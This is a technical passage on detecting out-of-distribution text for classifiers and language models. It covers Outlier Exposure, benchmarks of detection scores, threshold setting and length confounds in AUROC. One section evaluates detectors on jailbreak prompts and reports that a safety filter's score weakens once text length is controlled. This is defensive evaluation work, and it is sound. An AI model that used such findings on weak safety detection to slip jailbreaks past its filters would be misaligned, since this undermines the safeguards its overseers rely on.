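These invented figures show how the ranking changes. The first two columns of numbers are in bits per token, and the ratio is the first minus the second.

| Text | Film-review model | General model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
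| Typical film review | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| Film review with many rare names | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| One phrase repeated fifty times | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plainly worded newsgroup post | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The film-review model alone can't separate the post from the review with rare names, and it scores the repeated phrase as the most familiar text. The ratio scores both film reviews lower than the other two texts. The ratio would work less well if the general model had also been trained on many film reviews, because the two models' probabilities would then be closer.

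Colombo and colleagues left likelihood ratios out of their comparison because the ratios require extra language models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* reduces that difficulty by using a large language model as the general model and its fine-tuned version as the familiar one.

### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure changes the classifier instead of the formula applied to it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a classifier as usual and then continued training with a second set of texts that served as sample outliers. Let f_k(x) be the probability of label k. The loss is

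average over familiar texts of [−log f_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of H(x′)

where y is the correct label and H(x′) = −(1/K) × [log f_1(x′) + … + log f_K(x′)].

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the cross-entropy from a uniform distribution to the classifier's probabilities, which is smallest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, this term is 0.69 for an outlier with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.97 for one with 0.98 and 0.02. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities on the outliers. The researchers set λ to 1 for text so that accuracy on familiar examples would barely change. At test time, the anomaly score is still the negative of the MSP.

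Their film-review classifier was a two-layer GRU. They trained it on film reviews for five passes through the data, then for two more with sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as outliers. The outlier set included none of the test sources. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

| Unfamiliar source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | 86.8 |
| Multi30K | 58.5 | 88.3 |
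| WMT16 | 60.2 | 92.9 |
| IMDB | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| Yelp | 54.2 | 92.7 |
| Newsgroup texts, English Web Treebank | 63.8 | 90.1 |

Mean AUROC across all ten sources rose from 61.6% to about 90%. The paper's summary table gives 89.3%, and its detailed table gives 90.07%. The detailed table may come from a run that used Project Gutenberg books in place of Wikipedia, for which the paper reports 90.1%. The newsgroup classifier improved from 82.7% to 97.7%, and the question classifier from 82.1% to 99.3%.

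#### Why the outliers must resemble the training text

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that detection improved significantly when they preprocessed the outliers to look more like the familiar text. Without this step, a network can minimize the second term of the loss by learning a trivial difference between the two training sets.

If all the film reviews are in lower case and the Wikipedia sentences keep their capitals, the network could learn to give every class the same probability whenever it finds a capital letter. The loss would be low, but the network would have learned nothing about subject or style, and a newsgroup post in lower case could still get a confidence of 0.98. Putting the Wikipedia text in lower case removes that shortcut. The researchers did this for their character-level language model and also deleted characters that never occur in the Penn Treebank.

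Artificial outliers create a similar problem. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. Using more varied outliers helps more. Exposing an image classifier to 30 classes of outliers instead of ten raised its AUPR from 78.5% to 85.1%, but adding more classes after that hardly raised it further.

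#### Refinements and limits

Papadopoulos and colleagues changed the loss in two ways. They measured how far the predicted probabilities were from equal by adding up the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K, and they added a penalty for any gap between the classifier's average confidence on training texts and its training accuracy. For the film-review GRU, mean AUROC rose from 89.3% to 93.8%, and FPR90 fell from 27.3% to 17.9%. The question classifier's AUROC was already above 99%, and its results barely changed.

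Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that adding an extra label for outliers didn't work as well as training the classifier to give each existing label equal probability on outliers.

Sample outliers may not help with new classes that closely resemble the known ones. In the image experiments, exposure to varied outliers raised the AUROC of a scene classifier only from 61.5% to 63.1% on scene categories it had not learned. A classifier of 100 kinds of object improved from 75.4% to 75.7% on ten other kinds. None of the text experiments used withheld classes, so the 90% average for film reviews is not evidence that exposure to Wikipedia would help a bank's assistant detect unsupported banking requests.

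Exposure also made the film-review classifier better at flagging IMDB reviews, which is a drawback for an operator who wants to keep them.

### Eight scores on the same classifiers

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the test texts, encoders and training schedules differ. Baran and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark of eight scores that work with an already trained classifier. They trained RoBERTa Base five times for each task and used the settings that each score's inventors recommended.

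Besides the MSP and energy, the benchmark includes these scores:

- ReAct cuts off unusually large values inside the network before computing an output score.
- DICE keeps only some of the output layer's weights.
- KL-Matching compares a text's label probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.
- GradNorm uses the size of the gradients in the output layer.
- KNN measures the distance to nearby training vectors.
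- ViM combines the logits with information from the text's vector.

The first column of AUROCs below is for a news classifier tested on withheld news classes. The next two columns are averages over six pairs of datasets each, calculated from the paper's individual results. The semantic pairs come from the computing, politics and sports newsgroups, and the background pairs come from SST-2, IMDB and Yelp. The last column is for the news classifier tested on IMDB reviews.

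| Score | Withheld news classes | Semantic shift, newsgroups | Background shift, reviews | News against IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2 | 93.0 | 81.9 | 96.6 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 95.7 | 81.3 | 99.6 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 95.6 | 81.7 | 99.6 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 95.2 | 72.2 | 99.0 |
| KL-Matching | 62.9 | 78.2 | 49.7 | 92.5 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 53.3 | 47.8 | 76.6 |
| KNN | 80.1 | 96.6 | 92.3 | 99.8 |
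| ViM | 79.9 | 98.1 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

KNN and ViM, the two scores that measure where a text's vector lies relative to the training vectors, are clearly the best of the eight. They beat the MSP by about ten points on background shift and four to five on the newsgroup topics. KNN is the safer choice because ViM did worse than the MSP when the news classifier, trained on headlines of about ten words, was tested on long reviews. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM is sensitive to this combination of short training texts and long unfamiliar ones.

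KL-Matching sounds reasonable as a score, but it can reverse the ranking, so that unfamiliar texts look more typical than familiar ones. Suppose a sentiment classifier's average confidence in "positive" is 0.97 for the texts it labels positive. A familiar review with a confidence of 0.999 differs from that average, while an unfamiliar one with a confidence of 0.97 matches it, so KL-Matching ranks the unfamiliar review as more typical. This kind of effect may explain KL-Matching's AUROC of 32.0% when the classifier was trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp.

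The choice of score made less difference on the withheld news classes, where even KNN improved on the MSP by only six points.

The benchmark covers only output scores, including gradient-based variants, and distance scores. It omits Mahalanobis distance, language models and Outlier Exposure, so KNN's first place doesn't show how it compares with them. The researchers did not tune any of the scores, which may have put DICE at a disadvantage.

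### What recent work has changed

Hofmann and colleagues extended distance scores to models that generate text and have no classification layer. They used token vectors from the encoder of a summarizer trained on BBC articles to detect articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues from the SAMSum collection. They used AUROC to compare their method with others, including Deep SVDD, which learns to pull familiar vectors towards a central point.

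| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 54.3 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 80.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.0 | 86.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 88.4 |
| Deep SVDD | 75.8 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 91.6 |
| AP-OOD | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.9 |

All four methods detected chat dialogues almost perfectly. Attention pooling made the most difference for news from another publisher, which was the closest to the training text. KNN, the best all-round score in the 2023 benchmark, came last here, so a score's rank on one model and task may not carry over to another.

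The improvement was much smaller for translation from English to French. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the share of unfamiliar texts it accepted fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. Neither experiment involved a text classifier, so it is unclear whether attention pooling would help a film-review classifier as much.

AP-OOD can also combine distance scores with Outlier Exposure. If an operator has sample outliers, an extra loss term rewards large distances for them. The same detector can therefore train with no outliers, a few, or many, which helps when there is no large and varied collection of outliers, as for a less widely spoken language.

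New scores have improved results on existing test sets, but Saghir's warning about text length and Li, Lu and colleagues' objections to classifier-based detection remain unanswered.

### Which score to use

The best choice depends on what data the operator has and what kind of unfamiliar text is likely.

| Available data | New classes or unsupported requests | New source, style or domain |
|---|---|---|
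| Only the classifier's logits | Energy with several labels, the logit gap with two | The same scores, but they will miss many texts |
| Labelled training texts and the encoder's vectors | KNN, ViM or Mahalanobis distance | KNN, or Mahalanobis distance with averaged tokens and layers |
| Familiar texts without labels | Distance in a large frozen language model | Likelihood per token, or a likelihood ratio |
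| Varied sample outliers as well | Outlier Exposure, if the samples include near misses | Outlier Exposure, with formatting matched to the training text |

KNN is a sensible first choice because it needs the classifier's training data, which most operators have. It doesn't need a covariance matrix, and it did well on both kinds of shift in the 2023 benchmark. The Mahalanobis distance is also worth trying, once with the last layer's vector and once with an average over tokens and layers, because published results differ on which works better.

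Switching from the MSP to energy is unlikely to help with a two-label sentiment classifier. If the operator can retrain the classifier, Outlier Exposure improves detection much more, at least for recurrent networks, and requires only a little extra training. The sample outliers should be real texts on many subjects, with the same capitalization, punctuation and approximate length as the familiar texts. They should also include unsupported requests that resemble supported ones if the classifier needs to catch such requests. It will still miss some, as Larson and colleagues' best system did.

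A language model is most useful when the task's labels do little to separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones, as when a film studio wants to exclude restaurant reviews. Before relying on the model's likelihoods, the operator should read the unfamiliar texts it scores as most likely. If these are mostly repeated phrases or boilerplate, a likelihood ratio or a simple repetition filter may remove them.

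## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

A detector can't flag anything until someone chooses a threshold for its score. FAR95 uses the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts, so a researcher needs OOD texts to find it. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, BERT Large's threshold depended on the source of the OOD texts. But an operator has to choose one threshold before knowing what users will send.

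### Setting the threshold with familiar text

An operator does have familiar text, and that is enough to control false alarms.

1. Decide what share of familiar texts the system can afford to flag wrongly, such as 1%.
2. Set aside n familiar texts that played no part in training or tuning the classifier.
3. Compute their anomaly scores and sort them from highest to lowest.
4. Use the k-th highest score as the threshold, and flag any new text that scores above it.

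If new familiar texts come from the same distribution as the n held-out ones, and no scores are tied, a new text is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the order. The detector flags it if it lands in the top k, so

expected false alarm rate = k / (n + 1)

With 999 held-out texts and k = 10, the expected rate is 1%. The actual rate depends on which texts are in the sample. If p is the expected rate and n is the number of texts, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p) / (n + 2)], which is about 0.3 percentage points for 999 texts and 1 point for 99. A threshold set for a 1% rate using 99 texts could easily give a rate of 2%.

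Training texts are a poor substitute for held-out ones. Classifiers tend to be more confident on texts they have trained on, so a threshold set on them would be too low and false alarms would exceed the budget. Unsorted traffic may already contain OOD texts, so a threshold set on it controls the total number of flags instead of the number of false alarms. That may be acceptable if the limit is how many texts a reviewer can read.

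This procedure leaves recall unknown, and published metrics don't determine it. On RTE, BERT Large had an AUROC of 89% and a FAR95 of 29%, which are compatible with any recall from 0% to about 90% at a false alarm rate of 5%. For example, the ROC curve could stay at zero until the false alarm rate passed 5%, then jump almost to 95%, and the AUROC could still be 89%. Real curves are rarely that extreme, but an operator who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% should measure recall at that rate on each OOD test set. Each result applies only to texts like those in its test set.

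### When unfamiliar text is rare

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 texts, of which 1% are OOD. BERT Large's mean FAR95 over the five sources in the 2020 comparison was 30.5%. If we treat that as the false alarm rate at 95% recall, the detector catches 95 of the 100 OOD texts but also flags about 3,020 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 3% of the texts it flags are OOD.

The same detector looks very different when OOD text is more common:

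| OOD share of 10,000 texts | OOD texts caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 3,020 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 950 | 2,745 | 25.7% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,525 | 75.7% |

AUROC and FAR95 are the same in every row, so they can't warn an operator about this problem.

Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged texts. In the document-processing system that Baran and colleagues describe, a person reviews each one. At a minute per text, reading the 3,115 flagged texts would take about 52 hours. But only five of the 6,885 texts that pass would be OOD, which might justify the work if a missed text could do serious harm.

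A stricter threshold leaves fewer flagged texts to read. If 100 of 10,000 texts are OOD, a 1% false alarm rate produces 99 false alarms, so the detector would have to catch 99 of the 100 OOD texts for half its flags to be right. A 0.1% rate produces about ten false alarms, so the detector would need to catch only about ten OOD texts to reach the same proportion. An operator who needs most flags to be right may therefore have to set a strict threshold and accept that the detector misses most of the OOD texts.

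Once the system is running, the share of texts it flags provides a little information about how much OOD text is arriving. If q is that share and f is the false alarm rate,

OOD share ≥ (q − f) / (1 − f)

If f is 1% and the system flags 3% of its traffic, at least 2% of the traffic is OOD, assuming familiar text has not changed since the operator set the threshold. If it has changed, f may have risen. Reading a sample of the flagged texts should show whether the extra flags come from OOD text or from a higher f.

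Recall is harder to check after deployment. In the 1% example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged texts would contain fewer than one missed OOD text on average, so an operator would have to read many thousands of texts to estimate the miss rate.

### Detectors that track length

A high AUROC may reflect a difference in length between the two groups of test texts. Saghir studied this problem in a paper posted in April 2026 as *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*, then revised and retitled that October. Most of its scores come from the internal workings of language models, so the results apply only indirectly to a classifier's confidence.

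The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, with checks on five others of up to 7 billion parameters. The four main tasks treated ordinary texts as familiar and harmful or unwanted ones as OOD. The OOD texts were toxic chat prompts, hateful tweets, spam text messages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model ignore its safety rules.

One of the scores was attention entropy. In these models, each token draws on itself and the tokens before it, and the entropy measures how evenly it spreads its attention among them. The token at position t has t tokens to draw on, so its entropy can't exceed log t. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the maximum is

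(log 1 + log 2 + … + log T) / T ≈ log T − 1

The ordinary text messages averaged 21 tokens and the spam 51. With natural logarithms, the maximum score is 2.16 for a 21-token message and 2.99 for a 51-token one. A longer message can therefore have a higher score regardless of its content.

The next table compares the four tasks. The correlations are for Qwen3-0.6B, and the AUROCs are for an attention-based score on the larger Qwen3-4B, before controlling for length.

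| OOD texts | Average tokens, familiar / OOD | Size of correlation between attention entropy and length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27 / 28 | 0.84 | 58% |
| Toxic prompts | 32 / 83 | 0.85 | 69% |
| Spam | 21 / 51 | 0.90 | 94% |
| Jailbreaks | 103 / 331 | 0.91 | 95% |

Attention entropy correlated closely with text length on all four tasks. On hate speech, this could hardly help detection because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts were almost equally long, and the AUROC was the lowest of the four. Length inflates an AUROC only when the score correlates with length and the two groups differ in length. A score can therefore pass a test on one dataset and still be badly affected by length on another.

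The paper's first version concluded that several published attention-based detectors fall to chance when familiar and OOD texts have matching lengths. Saghir also used the confidence of WildGuard, a safety filter for conversations with language models, as a score, and reported that its AUROC fell from 80% to 54%. The test did not measure the accuracy of the filter's yes-or-no decisions.

The October revision makes narrower claims. CED, which the first version criticized, still has an AUROC of 82.8% on spam after matching. D²HScore, which uses changes in a text's vectors from layer to layer, shows the clearest collapse, dropping to 53.0% on spam. The revised results support testing every detector for length effects, but not dismissing all attention-based scores.

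### When the score and the label share a cause

Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about AUROC in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They study error detection for generated answers, which tests whether a model's uncertainty is higher on its wrong answers. The labels "right" and "wrong" often come from an automatic measure such as ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with a reference. If answer length affects both the uncertainty score and this measure, it distorts the AUROC.

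Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are wrong. The uncertainty score depends only on length and is higher for every long answer than for any short one, so its true AUROC is 50%. Now suppose the automatic measure labels 70% of the long answers wrong but only 30% of the short ones.

An answer labelled wrong is then long with probability 0.7, and one labelled right is short with probability 0.7. If we pick one of each at random, the score ranks them correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They tie, because they have the same length, with probability 0.42. Ties count as half, so the measured AUROC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 70%, even though the score contains no information about which answers are actually wrong.

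Random mistakes in the labels would pull a useful score towards 50%. A length bias shared by the labels and some methods is worse for comparing methods, because it favors those methods and can change which one ranks first. Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of judging correctness on four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods, and found that length bias distorted the results. Using a language model as the judge produced the least length bias.

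In OOD detection, the labels are usually correct because they record where each text came from, such as a newsgroup. But if the researcher's newsgroup posts are long and the familiar reviews are short, a score that depends only on length can have a high AUROC, which will disappear when the posts are short.

### Matching the lengths

Length-matched evaluation removes this advantage by comparing familiar and OOD texts of similar length. Saghir divided the texts into ten length bins and drew a subsample within each. A simple version keeps equal numbers of familiar and OOD texts in every bin, as in this invented example:

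| Tokens | Familiar texts | OOD texts | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 41 or more | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 30 |

A detector that used only a text's length bin would have an AUROC of 89% before matching and exactly 50% afterwards. The bins must be narrow enough that length differences within them don't matter, and the last bin here may be too wide.

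Matching can leave scores above or below 50%. On jailbreaks, Saghir measured the distance from each prompt to nearby familiar ones at different depths in Qwen3-0.6B. With the vectors that enter the first layer, matching lowered the AUROC from 75.9% to 38.9%. With the last layer's vectors, the matched AUROC was 68.4%, so the model's processing had added information beyond length.

Matching makes the test set smaller and less typical. In the example, the standard error of a useless score's AUROC rises from 4.1 to 7.5 points. Saghir started with 200 texts per class and ended with 118 to 364 in total, depending on the task.

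If unsupported requests are usually longer than supported ones, ignoring length makes detection worse. An operator who believes they are can easily add a length rule to the system, then use the matched AUROC to check whether a more complicated detector adds anything to that rule.

Another option is to report results for each range of lengths, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) does. In one of its tests, on answers that a passage doesn't support, a detector based on sentence embeddings had an AUROC of 47% to 55% in every range, so its failure had little to do with length. A detector based on a language model's internal vectors was nearly perfect up to 256 tokens but did worse above 1,000. Between 256 and 1,000 tokens, it reached 85.3% once its stored reference examples included longer texts. The reference examples for a distance score should therefore include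 familiar texts of every length that users are likely to send.

### Useful information, backward ranking

The October revision of Saghir's paper is mainly about scores that rank texts in the wrong order even after the texts are matched for length. On hate speech, a linear classifier trained with labels for both groups had an AUROC of 64.4%, while a distance score that used the same features but learned only from familiar texts had 44.4%. The ranking was also reversed for irony in tweets, at 43.5%, and for the Civil Comments dataset, at 46.7%.

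In these tests, the OOD texts had a center farther from the familiar average but were more tightly grouped. Suppose a detector uses nine independent features, scaled so that familiar texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on each. A familiar text's squared distance from the center averages 9. Suppose the OOD texts are centered 1.5 units away on one feature and have a standard deviation of 0.8 on all nine. Their squared distance averages 1.5² + 9 × 0.8² = 8.01, so they look slightly more typical than the familiar texts.

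If all the features follow bell curves, the shifted feature alone has an AUROC of 88%, while distance has about 44%. An operator without OOD labels can't tell which feature to use. Saghir also tried equalizing the spread of the two groups, which requires labels. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### A checking procedure

1. Use length alone as a detector and compute its AUROC. A result of 15% is as much of a warning as 85%, because it means the OOD texts are easy to recognize by being short. If length does about as well as the detector, the detector may only be measuring length. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) ran a similar check on a method that estimates the quality of a language model's answers from the entropy of its predictions. Length alone predicted quality well for only one of nine models, Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.75. For that model, length remains a possible explanation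 of the method's results.

2. Match the lengths and compute the detector's AUROC again, with several random draws. If it falls close to 50%, either use a plain length rule or try another score. If hardly any texts remain, as would happen with Baran and colleagues' news headlines and IMDB reviews, the groups overlap too little for matching. In that case, cut random passages of headline length from the reviews, bearing in mind that this tests the detector on fragments.

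3. Fix the threshold using familiar text, then report recall and AUROC for each OOD set separately. The failure to look for is one source with much lower recall than the rest, which an average would hide. If users are likely to send that kind of text, try a different encoder or score, or use Outlier Exposure with similar samples. Keep some sources out of these adjustments for a final test.

4. Look for any AUROC below 50%. First make sure that higher scores mean "more anomalous" and that the calculation gives ties half credit. Then compare the shortfall with the standard error. If the reversal is real and the task's labels apply to the texts, measure the classifier's accuracy on them, since its high confidence may be justified. Don't reverse the score to fix one source, because that may ruin detection on the others.

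5. Plot the confidence distributions of familiar and OOD texts on the same axes, and mark the threshold. If the OOD texts are mostly to the right of the familiar ones, the ranking is backward. A small cluster of OOD texts at very high confidence explains a poor FAR95 alongside a good AUROC, and reading those texts may reveal a shared phrase or format. A tall spike at exactly 1 suggests rounding, so plot the gap between the logits instead. If many familiar texts lie just above the threshold, a slight drop in confidence would cause a flood of false alarms, and the operator should leave more room.

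6. Retrain the classifier from several random seeds and repeat the tests. Across Baran and colleagues' five training runs on news headlines, the standard deviation of the MSP's AUROC was 0.3 points on withheld news classes but 3.1 on IMDB. With 20,000 IMDB reviews in the test, sampling error is far too small to explain the second figure. If results vary this much, report the worst run as well as the average, and test the particular classifier that will go into service. Its threshold must come from its own scores on held-out text, because a cutoff that gives one training run a 1% false alarm rate may give another run a different rate.
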